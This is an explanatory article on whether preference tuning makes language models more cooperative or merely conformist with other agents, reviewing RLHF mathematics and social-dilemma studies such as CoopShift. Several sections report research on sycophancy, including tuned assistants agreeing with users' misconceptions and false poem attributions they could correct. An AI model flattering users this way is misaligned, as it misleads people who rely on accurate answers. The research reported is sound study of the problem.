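# Does preference tuning make language models more cooperative or more conformist with other agents?

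## What preference tuning is, and how cooperation differs from conformity

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Preference tuning is a late stage in its training, when developers adjust the model using judgements of which of two answers is better. This stage does much to turn a text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT. People who compare answers sometimes pick the more agreeable one, and many researchers suspect that models tuned on such choices become too agreeable with other agents as well. An agent here is any party that makes its own moves, whether a person, a scripted program or another language model.

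Cooperation, as economists use the word, means choosing an action that serves a group at some cost to oneself. Conformity means changing one's answer or action to match what others have said or done. A model that keeps paying into a common fund while its partners pay nothing is cooperating, but if it stops because they stopped, it is only conforming. Researchers can easily confuse the two if they record only how often a model cooperates.

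### From base model to tuned model

Language models are first trained on an enormous collection of web pages, encyclopedic text and computer code. This stage produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions, since the web contains both kinds of continuation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect written examples of good answers to instructions and train the model to predict those answers. This stage changes the training text but hardly changes the learning method.

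Preference tuning comes next. People, often crowd-workers, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The best-known way of using these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process. Developers first train a reward model (which the paper calls a preference model), a second network that learns from the choices to score any answer. They then train the language model by trial and error to write answers that score well. Some developers now use an AI system to make some of the judgements. For Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023, people judged helpfulness and an AI judged harmlessness.

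Researchers call all training after the base stage post-training, and they use lineage to mean a base model together with the tuned versions made from it. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures the combined effect of all the post-training stages, not the effect of preference tuning alone. Only a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) taken between SFT and preference tuning can separate their effects.

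### What the RLHF objective does to a probability

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives each answer y a reward r(y) and takes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to be

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

A reward difference of 0 means that raters split evenly. A difference of 1 means that about 73% of them choose the better-scoring answer.

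The second step does not simply chase the highest score, because a model free to do so would drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y to some prompt, and q(y) for the probability after tuning. RLHF looks for the q that maximises

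expected reward − β × KL(q ‖ p).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the answers that the tuned model gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily tuning penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states in the same convention:

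q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The q above is optimal because the objective for any candidate model equals β × log Z minus β times the candidate's divergence from q. The first term is the same for every candidate, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the candidate equals q.

Suppose another agent proposes a deal and the model can reply only "accept" or "refuse". The reference model accepts with probability 0.6, so its odds of accepting are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Suppose also that the reward for accepting is 1 higher than the reward for refusing, and that β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the odds by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, which gives odds of about 11.1 and a probability of about 0.92. With β = 2, which penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily, the same difference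 in reward raises the probability only to about 0.71.

In the formula, tuning amplifies whatever the reward favours, whether that is accepting or refusing. If the reward for refusing were higher by 1, the probability of accepting would fall from 0.6 to 0.17. To argue that tuning makes models agreeable, one therefore has to show that the reward favours agreeable responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a related method that pursues the same objective in fewer steps. The solution above can be rearranged to express an answer's reward in terms of the ratio q(y)/p(y) and Z. Z cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, uses this to write the probability of a rater's choice in terms of the two language models alone. Developers can then fit the tuned model directly to the pairs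 of answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Raters' preferences still influence the tuned model through these pairs.

### Do raters favour agreement?

The expectation that preference tuning affects how models deal with other agents rests on two assumptions: that raters reward agreement more than accuracy warrants, and that models carry the habit of agreeing over from users to other agents. The second is plausible because when researchers connect two chat models, each usually receives the other's messages where user messages appeared during training. A rival's offer therefore has the same format as a user's request. Experiments would have to test whether the model treats the two alike, since evidence about raters doesn't show this.

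Sharma and colleagues did the early work on the raters themselves, studying sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human judgements collected by Anthropic and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

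A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model if training runs close to the optimum and the penalty for departing from the reference model is small. If raters choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time, other things equal, the Bradley–Terry model assigns it a reward advantage of about 0.24. At the optimum, this advantage raises the probability of the agreeable answer from 0.6 in the reference model to 0.71 when the penalty weight β is 0.5, and to 0.94 when β is 0.1. Real training stops somewhere short of that optimum, and many other features of an answer also affect its reward.

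Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared sycophantic answers, which agreed persuasively, with corrections. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers also generally chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

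*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports mixed effects of optimisation. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, but two forms decreased when the reward model was used to select the best of up to 32 sampled answers. Sycophancy was also present at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already contributed some of it. Cooperative behaviour in a finished assistant may likewise predate its preference tuning.

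Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when the push goes which way. They prove that, at the optimum, tuning raises the frequency of a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated, among the reference model's own answers, with the exponential weight exp(r/β). For a yes-or-no behaviour that the reference model shows with probability p, the change is

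p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z,

where M₁ is the average weight of the answers that show the behaviour and M₀ that of the answers that do not. In the case of the proposed deal this is 0.24 × 6.39 / 4.83, or 0.32, the rise from 0.60 to 0.92. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the coefficient here, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.)

Tuning has little effect on a reference model that is already nearly certain, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero. Since the weights are exponential, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones, so knowing which kind of answer raters prefer in most pairs is not enough to predict the effect of tuning.

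Shapira and colleagues then measured real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the top-scoring answer from larger sets of samples made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. A checkpoint tuned by RLHF was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the reward models still favoured the correction on most of the questions.

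The latest work makes raters' preference for validation look even weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three sets of human judgements. They calculated how often the preferred answer was more validating than its rival, minus how often it was less validating. The margin was 10.6 points in Anthropic's set, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of an open website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

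However, there are large exceptions. For claims about morals or personal relations that the grader judged invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even when data full of valid claims rewards agreement for good reasons, it may still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward.

If judgements from different sources reward agreement to different degrees, and some even penalize it, we should not expect preference tuning to have a single effect on how models treat other agents. Two developers could run the same algorithm on different data and get opposite results.

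### Where the claim began

The best-known early observation comes from Smallville, a game world with 25 inhabitants that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built for *Generative Agents*. Each inhabitant had a written identity, a memory of past events and a routine for planning the day, and ChatGPT generated their words and decisions. At the start, one of them, Isabella Rodriguez, intended to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café. Over two simulated days, the inhabitants told one another about it.

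Other agents suggested ideas for Isabella's party, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. These ideas did not match the interests the researchers had written for her, but she "rarely said no". Over time, the suggestions changed the interests she said she had, and when asked about English literature, she said she was very interested. Park and colleagues wrote that instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions after its base training, "seemed to make the agents overly cooperative with one another". They listed this as a possible effect and did not test it.

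The behavior they describe is closer to conformity and concession than to cooperation in an economist's sense. Isabella compromised on her own plans without a reason, and no group project required it. Some inhabitants also refused invitations. Of the twelve invited to the party, five came. When interviewed afterwards, three of the seven absentees cited other commitments (a painter had a show to prepare). The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to attend, which is agreeable but hardly cooperative.

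Economists and computer scientists soon had models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both receive a reward R if they cooperate and a punishment P if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S. The game requires T > R > P > S. Suppose the values are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore gives a player more whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

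Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, had GPT-3.5 play a single-round prisoner's dilemma many times. It cooperated in about 65% of cases, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments. The model was also more generous than people in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review of this kind of simulation, reports that about 28% of the model's replies in the prisoner's dilemma named no clear choice. The cooperation rate deserves some caution because it depends on how those replies are counted.

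In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play repeated games against opponents that cooperated at random, each with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and they ran each pairing 100 times. Before the games, they questioned the models about the rules and the record of play, to make sure that odd choices did not come from misreading. They compared the models with humans using results from earlier laboratory studies.

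The models differed more than the title suggests. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents who cooperated less than 40% of the time, but its cooperation rose steeply as the opponent's rate passed 60 or 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds with opponents who mostly defected, and did not always cooperate with opponents who never defected. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it nearly always did too. Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperate more than people do, and that Llama 3 plays more like people.

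One of their preliminary tests shows how much the prompt can matter. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 began defecting too within about ten rounds. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. When the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated fully, even though its opponent never had. The same model, with the same weights, could therefore look prudent or like a pushover depending on how much history the prompt included.

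None of these three studies used a base model as a control. Park and colleagues ran their town on ChatGPT alone and left comparisons between underlying models to future work. Brookins and DeBacker's replication files show that they used only gpt-3.5-turbo, which they ran in June 2023. Fontana and colleagues used three tuned models, Llama-2-70b-chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo, although Meta had released base versions of both Llama models.

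If a tuned model cooperates more than people do, the cause may be its tuning, but it may equally be the wording of the prompt or the base model's training data, which includes a great deal of writing in praise of cooperation. Comparing the model with people is not enough to distinguish these causes. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a review of social simulation with language models, still treats the pull of alignment towards socially approved answers as a possibility that needs direct evaluation. Some later studies, including *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), compare base checkpoints with tuned ones.

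### The public goods game

Larger groups need a different game, and the public goods game is the usual choice. Each player holds one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pool. The pool grows by some factor and everyone gets an equal share, contributors and others alike. Let a be 1 if a player contributes and 0 if not, let k be the number of contributors in the whole group, and let α be the amount that each contributed unit returns to every player. The player's payoff is

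1 − a + αk.

In the version that Liu and colleagues use, α equals the factor by which the pool grows divided by the number of players. With three players and a factor of 1.8, α is 0.6, and a player faces these payoffs:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Keeping the unit pays 0.4 more than contributing it in every row. This difference, 1 − α, is the private cost of contributing. If all three players contribute, they earn 1.8 each, and if all three keep, they earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 2.2, while the two contributors earn 1.2 each. Individual and group interests conflict whenever α is below 1, so that a contribution loses money for the player who makes it, and the number of players times α is above 1, so that it makes money for the group. Games with this structure, including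 the prisoner's dilemma, are called social dilemmas. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player takes the cooperative action.

### Three policies that can look alike

A cooperation rate is a summary of choices, and quite different rules can produce the same one. Consider a player who always cooperates, a player who copies what the others did in the previous round (opening with cooperation), and a player who maximises its own payoff. Put each in the three-player game with partners whose moves are fixed in advance:

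| Policy | Against two steady cooperators | Against two steady defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Contributes, earns 1.8 a round | Contributes, earns 0.6 a round |
| Copy the others | Contributes, earns 1.8 a round | Contributes once, then keeps and earns 1.0 |
| Maximise own payoff | Keeps, earns 2.2 a round | Keeps, earns 1.0 a round |

Each policy has a different pair of entries, so an experiment needs both cooperating and defecting partners to identify the policy. Defecting partners distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a copier, and cooperating partners distinguish a copier from a player that maximises its own payoff.

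The partners must also be unable to retaliate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a partner might play Grim Trigger, which means cooperating until the other player first defects and defecting in every round after that. Defecting against this partner gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of a further round is always at least one third, even a selfish player does best by cooperating. High cooperation in a long game with responsive partners therefore doesn't prove goodwill.

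The random opponents in Fontana and colleagues' study meet this condition, since nothing the model did could change their behaviour, and defecting in every round would have earned the most against all of them. None of the three models maximised its payoff in this way. Even Llama 3, the least cooperative, did not exploit an opponent that always cooperated. None of the models cooperated unconditionally either. When Fontana and colleagues compared the models' play with known strategies, Grim Trigger fitted best against unreliable opponents, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 came closest to Always Cooperate against more reliable ones, so strict copying was not the best description. The models could not establish that their opponents' moves were unaffected by their own, so some of this cooperation may have been aimed at getting cooperation in return.

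Many experiments instead use self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model. Three unconditional cooperators will all contribute in every round. So will three copiers who start by cooperating, because each sees the other two contribute. However many rounds they play, the two groups produce identical records unless a player defects. The copiers would then copy the defection, while the unconditional cooperators would keep contributing.

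In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, a small study from a high school in Virginia, Gao and Raffo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a tuned model, play 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 with changing partners, using the payoffs above. The model cooperated in every round, whereas people in an earlier experiment had cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. It scored 300 points in each setting, or 3 a round, so its partners never defected either. These results are consistent with unconditional cooperation, and with the fixed partner they are equally consistent with copying. A model that always chose the first option listed would also have scored the same, because the prompt put "Blue" before "Yellow" and Blue was always the cooperative move.

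Self-play has a second drawback for comparing stages of training. Liu and colleagues point out that replacing the SFT checkpoint with its preference-tuned successor changes the player, its partners and the history they generate. A small difference in the first few rounds can grow into a large one later. Showing both checkpoints the same record of past play and asking each for its next move avoids this problem.

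Even if a model clearly copies other agents, it could be either reciprocating or conforming. Copying is often a good strategy in a repeated game. Tit For Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, won the tournament of strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. This kind of copying is reciprocity, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection, giving the partner a reason to cooperate. A conforming model would make the same sequence of choices because the majority made them.

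Conformity therefore also needs to be tested without payoffs. The simplest test is to ask a model a factual question with a known answer after others have answered it wrongly. Nobody can reward or punish the reply, so reciprocity can't explain agreement with the wrong answer, but ignorance still could, because a model that is unsure may reasonably take others' answers as evidence. Sharma and colleagues controlled for ignorance in one of their sycophancy experiments. They chose 15 famous poems, checked that each of five assistants could name the author, and then asked for an analysis in a prompt that credited the poem to someone else. The assistants often went along with the false attribution although they could name the true author. The false attribution came from a user, and all five assistants were tuned. A test of conformity between agents needs the same check on prior knowledge, but the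 wrong answers should come from peers, and a base model should be tested alongside the tuned one.

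## Seven model families compared at each training stage in repeated games

In October 2026 Liu and colleagues published *CoopShift*, which follows seven model families from the base model through SFT to a later checkpoint and has each version play seven social dilemmas. If preference tuning made models too cooperative, cooperation should rise between SFT and the later checkpoint. In repeated games it mostly fell or barely changed at that stage, after a larger fall between the base model and SFT. These averages hide a lot of variation, and several of the base models may not have been responding to the games at all.

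### The memory curse

*CoopShift* builds on an experiment that several of the same researchers published in May. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether models cooperate better when they can see more of the earlier rounds. Game theory gives some reason to expect this, since a player can only reward or punish what it remembers. The researchers ran seven released models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, through four social dilemmas. Each model played up to 500 rounds in self-play, and the prompt showed between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds.

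Seeing a longer history of play lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma decisions with two visible rounds and in 21% with eighty. Some of the 18 declines were slight (Mistral-7B went from 38% to 35% in a game of trust), and in the other ten combinations cooperation stayed high. Models usually cooperated less with no history than with a short one. With none, six of the seven models contributed less than 12% of the time in the public goods game.

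To test whether the length or the content of the record reduced cooperation, the researchers took the trust game with eighty visible rounds and replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The record stayed the same length, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The models were therefore reacting to defections in the record, which in self-play are the model's own. One stray defection draws a response that stays in the prompt for many rounds, and later choices follow the pattern.

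Written reasoning often made this worse. With eighty rounds of the trust game visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% of the time when it reasoned first. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation collapsed either way.

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning from the public goods game, keeping only examples that focused on long-term consequences. With eighty visible rounds, its contributions rose from 50% to nearly 100%. Its cooperation also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training data. The researchers selected examples only by style of reasoning, but 98% of those they kept ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Either way, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written examples was enough to remove the effect of history in this model. SFT is therefore an obvious place to look for the source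 of the effect, but *The Memory Curse* did not compare stages of training.

### Lineages, games and measurements

The seven lineages in *CoopShift* are OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr, Tülu 3, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade. Three start from another developer's base model: Zephyr from Mistral 7B, Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 8B and Nemotron-Cascade from Qwen3 8B. For each lineage, Liu and colleagues tested the base model, an SFT checkpoint and one later checkpoint, 21 models in all.

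Four of the later checkpoints (OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu 3) come from DPO, and two (InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade) come from RLHF. The seventh, DeepSeekMath, was trained on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, which is not preference tuning. The paper calls all seven "aligned" and averages over them, so its figures for the last step do not measure the effect of preference tuning alone. The seven are called final checkpoints below.

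| Game | Cooperative action | Temptation or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute a unit to the pool | Keeping the unit pays more |
| Common-pool resource | Take little from a shared stock | Taking more pays more but lowers everyone's return per unit |
| Donation | Pay a cost to benefit each of two others | Giving nothing saves the cost |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that everyone gets if at least one player pays | Someone else may pay |
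| Assurance | Join a project that needs two or three members | Joining pays nothing if too few join, while staying out is safe |
| Trust | Invest (one player) or return part of the proceeds (two players) | The two trustees can keep everything |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claim a high amount | The lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher one pays a penalty |

In the common-pool and donation games, as in the public goods game, a player gets a higher payoff in the current round by defecting, whatever the others do. But even a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate in the volunteer's dilemma and the assurance game. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who expects nobody else to volunteer does best by volunteering. In the assurance game, a player who expects the others to join does best by joining too.

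Varying the payoffs gave 84 settings. In each setting, every checkpoint made 20 single decisions, with no mention of past or future rounds, and played ten games of 200 rounds in self-play. It saw the last 2 rounds in five of these games and the last 40 in the other five. The prompts for repeated play followed a format from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation. They included a 99% chance of another round and an instruction to maximise long-run points. The model wrote a rationale and then chose an action label.

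### Cooperation with forty visible rounds

Liu and colleagues averaged results across the seven model families at each of four payoff values per game, from the most to the least favourable for cooperation. Each range below spans those four averages.

| Game | Base | SFT | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Common-pool resource | 62–68% | 27–33% | 20–26% |
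| Donation | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 70–81% | 42–52% | 34–46% |
| Assurance | 86–87% | 72–81% | 70–85% |
| Traveler's dilemma (size of claim, 0 to 100) | 38–41 | 67 | 60–63 |

The six games with two actions, including trust, have 68 payoff settings in total. Average cooperation was lower after SFT than in the base models in 66 of these settings, and lower in the final models than in the base models in 64. Groups of tuned models also earned less on average in the public goods and donation games, where every contribution adds a fixed amount to the group's total. The traveler's dilemma was the only game where tuning had the opposite effect, leading to higher and thus more cooperative claims.

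Tuned models also responded more to incentives. To measure this, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the cooperation rates at the four payoff values and calculated the drop from one end of the line to the other. In the public goods game, the drop was 2.9 percentage points for base models, 9.8 after SFT and 10.5 at the final checkpoint. In the assurance game, it was 0, 7.7 and 12. The volunteer's dilemma was an exception, with similar drops for base models (9.8) and after SFT (10.2).

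At face value, these results contradict the suspicion that tuning makes models too cooperative. They would mean that base models cooperate readily and that tuning makes them less cooperative.

### Whether the base models were cooperating

A model that ignored the game and picked one of two labels at random would cooperate about half the time in every game and at every payoff. The base models' average cooperation rates in the public goods and donation games look like this. In the public goods game, they moved by less than 3 points while the private cost of contributing tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 of a unit, and in the donation game they hardly moved.

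The appendices to *CoopShift* give the results for each model family, and almost none of the base models behaved like the average. The table below averages these results over the four payoff values, again with forty visible rounds.

| Lineage | Public goods: base | SFT | Final | Donation: base | SFT | Final | Traveler's claim: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 86 |
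| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 4 |
| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% | 27% | 15% | 32 |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% | 14% | 6% | 27 |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 31% | 35% | 37 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 58 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% | 9% | 4% | 32 |

Two base models did behave much like a coin flip, contributing at nearly the same rate whatever the payoff. Mistral, the base of Zephyr, contributed 48 or 49% of the time at every payoff value, and the InternLM2 base contributed 35 to 38% of the time. InternLM2's average also stayed between 36 and 44% in the common-pool, donation, volunteer's and assurance games, although their incentives differ greatly. Mistral did distinguish between some games, joining the assurance project 73% of the time, so indifference fits InternLM2 better.

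The base models of SmolLM2, Tülu 3 and DeepSeekMath contributed at least 98% of the time whatever the payoff. They could have been cooperating unconditionally or just picking the same label each time. In the prompts for *The Memory Curse*, the first label, A0, was the cooperative action in all three two-action games and the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. If *CoopShift* ordered its options the same way, a model that always picked the first label would cooperate in every two-action game with symmetric roles and claim the minimum in the traveler's dilemma. The SmolLM2 base came close to this pattern, cooperating more than 99% of the time in each of those five two-action games and claiming an average of 4 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the traveler's dilemma.

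The other two are less extreme, with claims of around 30, but all seven base models show the same general pattern. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 made the highest claims and almost never donated, whereas a general disposition to cooperate should produce both high claims and high donations.

OLMo 3 and Qwen3 are also the two base models that clearly followed the payoffs, so their behaviour shouldn't be dismissed as noise. Both defected almost always in the donation game, where defecting is always better for the individual, and joined at least 96% of the time in the assurance game, where joining can be the best reply. As the cost of volunteering rose from an eighth to seven eighths of the benefit, OLMo 3's volunteering rate fell from 83% to 30% and Qwen3's from 98% to 82%. The other five base models barely reacted, so these two account for nearly all of the average base response in that game.

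SFT lowered public goods cooperation by about 20 points on average. Cooperation fell by 61 to 63 points in the three lineages whose base models always contributed, but rose by 11 on average in the other four, mostly because of Nemotron-Cascade. Whether SFT made these models less cooperative in this game therefore depends largely on whether those three base models were cooperating or repeating a label. Leaving out the same three lineages shrinks the fall in the donation game from 40 points to 7, but cooperation in the common-pool game still falls by about 18 points.

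In the common-pool game, the Llama 3.1 base took the restrained action 92, 75, 77 and 91% of the time as the temptation to take more rose in four equal steps, and DeepSeekMath's base shows a similar dip. Steadily rising incentives cannot easily explain this pattern. The two middle payoff values belong to an amended set (the original set had only one middle value), so some difference in how the researchers collected those runs may be responsible.

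### How much SFT and the last step add to the memory curse

*CoopShift* bases its central claim on comparing short and long records. For each lineage, Liu and colleagues averaged cooperation rates across the six two-action games, then subtracted the rate with 2 visible rounds from the rate with 40. On average, the longer record lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 at the final checkpoint.

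| Lineage | Base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |

SFT thus adds 6.9 points to the decline and the last step adds 2.8. Both estimates are imprecise because there are only seven lineages. The 95% intervals, calculated from the spread of the seven values, are about 0.2 to 13.7 points for SFT and −1.2 to 6.9 for the last step. Excluding DeepSeekMath, whose last step was not preference tuning, lowers the 2.8 to 2.6, and the interval still includes zero. So most of the average amplification occurs before preference tuning starts.

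The base models are also a flawed baseline here, because a model that cooperates in nearly every round gives its copies almost no defections to react to, however long the record. The near-zero changes for the SmolLM2, Tülu 3 and DeepSeekMath bases may therefore reflect a lack of defections. In the other four lineages, the decline is on average 4.6 points larger after SFT and 6.3 points larger at the final checkpoint than in the base models. This effect is weaker than the headline result, and it holds in three of the four lineages but reverses in InternLM2.

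InternLM2's base model showed no visible response to payoffs, yet it dropped 7.6 points when the record grew longer. Base models are trained to continue text, so it may have been continuing the sequence of moves in the prompt. That would be closer to conformity than to reciprocity, although self-play cannot establish it.

### From one decision to two hundred rounds

The difference between final checkpoints and their SFT predecessors depends on whether the game is one-shot or repeated. In public goods games, the final checkpoints contributed more often by 8.6 points in one-shot play, but less often by 0.8 points in repeated play with forty visible rounds. The volunteer's dilemma shows the clearest reversal. The final checkpoints were 2.7 points ahead in one-shot play and 7.3 points behind in repeated play, and the difference moved in this direction in all seven lineages. In the common-pool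 game, they went from 3.5 points ahead to 7.1 behind. The difference hardly changed in the assurance game and moved slightly in the final checkpoints' favour in the trust game.

Feedback could produce such a reversal. Suppose a model contributes with probability a + b × s, where s is the share of players who contributed in the previous round. The term a is its probability of contributing when nobody did in the previous round, and b measures how strongly it responds to others. If copies of the model play together for long enough, their average contribution rate settles at a / (1 − b), the solution to s = a + b × s.

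Suppose an invented SFT model has a = 0.3 and b = 0.3, and its tuned successor, also invented, has a = 0.1 and b = 0.7. The SFT model contributes 50% of the time in the first round and soon settles at about 43%. The tuned model starts at 60%, falls to 52% and then 46% in the next two rounds, and eventually reaches 33%. It starts 10 points above the SFT model but ends about 10 points below it, because it responds more strongly to partners who also hold back. Someone who tested only the first decision would conclude that tuning had made the model more cooperative.

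Liu and colleagues suggest such a mechanism but did not fit one. A one-shot prompt also lacks the wording about future rounds and long-run points found in a repeated-game prompt. Studies that use models to predict human play likewise find that tuned models have an advantage on one-shot decisions.

### The same record for both checkpoints

Liu and colleagues also showed the SFT and final checkpoints identical records from saved public goods games, so that changes in the partners would not affect the comparison. In a second condition, they hid the record but kept the rules and instructions.

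When the prompt said that the game would probably continue, SFT checkpoints contributed 41.9% of the time and final checkpoints 41.4%. Hiding the record of past rounds raised these rates to about 58% and 63%. On average, the last training step therefore made almost no difference when the models saw the same record, and increased contributions slightly when they saw none. This fits the pattern in the one-shot games. The average may again hide opposite changes in different lineages, since the standard deviation of the rates across lineages was more than 30 points.

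A variant of this test comes closer to separating reciprocity from conformity. The prompt announced that the current round was the last, so contributing could not earn future rewards and withholding could not influence how others played later. A purely strategic player should therefore ignore the record of earlier moves, but showing it lowered contributions by 15.7 points in SFT checkpoints and 12 points in final ones. The drop could reflect retaliation for its own sake or imitation of those moves. Results varied widely across lineages, especially at the final checkpoint, where the standard deviation was 32 points, so this only hints at a general pattern.

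A third test used scripted records, such as everyone cooperating or only the partners cooperating, and included base models. Averaged over training stages, the models in the public goods game contributed 74% of the time when told that the round was the last and 73% when told that another would probably follow. In the common-pool game, being told that another round would probably follow raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 at the final checkpoint. Training therefore made the models more responsive to the future in that game, and this time they responded by cooperating more.

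### Nemotron-Cascade at seven stages

Most developers release few intermediate checkpoints. NVIDIA released more for Nemotron-Cascade, which let Liu and colleagues follow one lineage through seven stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes SFT followed by RLHF, then reinforcement learning on instruction-following, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order. Only RLHF is preference tuning. The instruction-following stage rewards answers that obey explicit constraints, and the later stages reward correct answers, programs that pass tests and good code repairs.

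The rates below average the five two-action games other than trust.

| Stage | One decision | Repeated, 2 rounds visible | Repeated, 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| SFT | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 58% | 39% |
| Instruction-following | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 65% | 54% |
| Code | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Software engineering | 62% | 62% | 52% |

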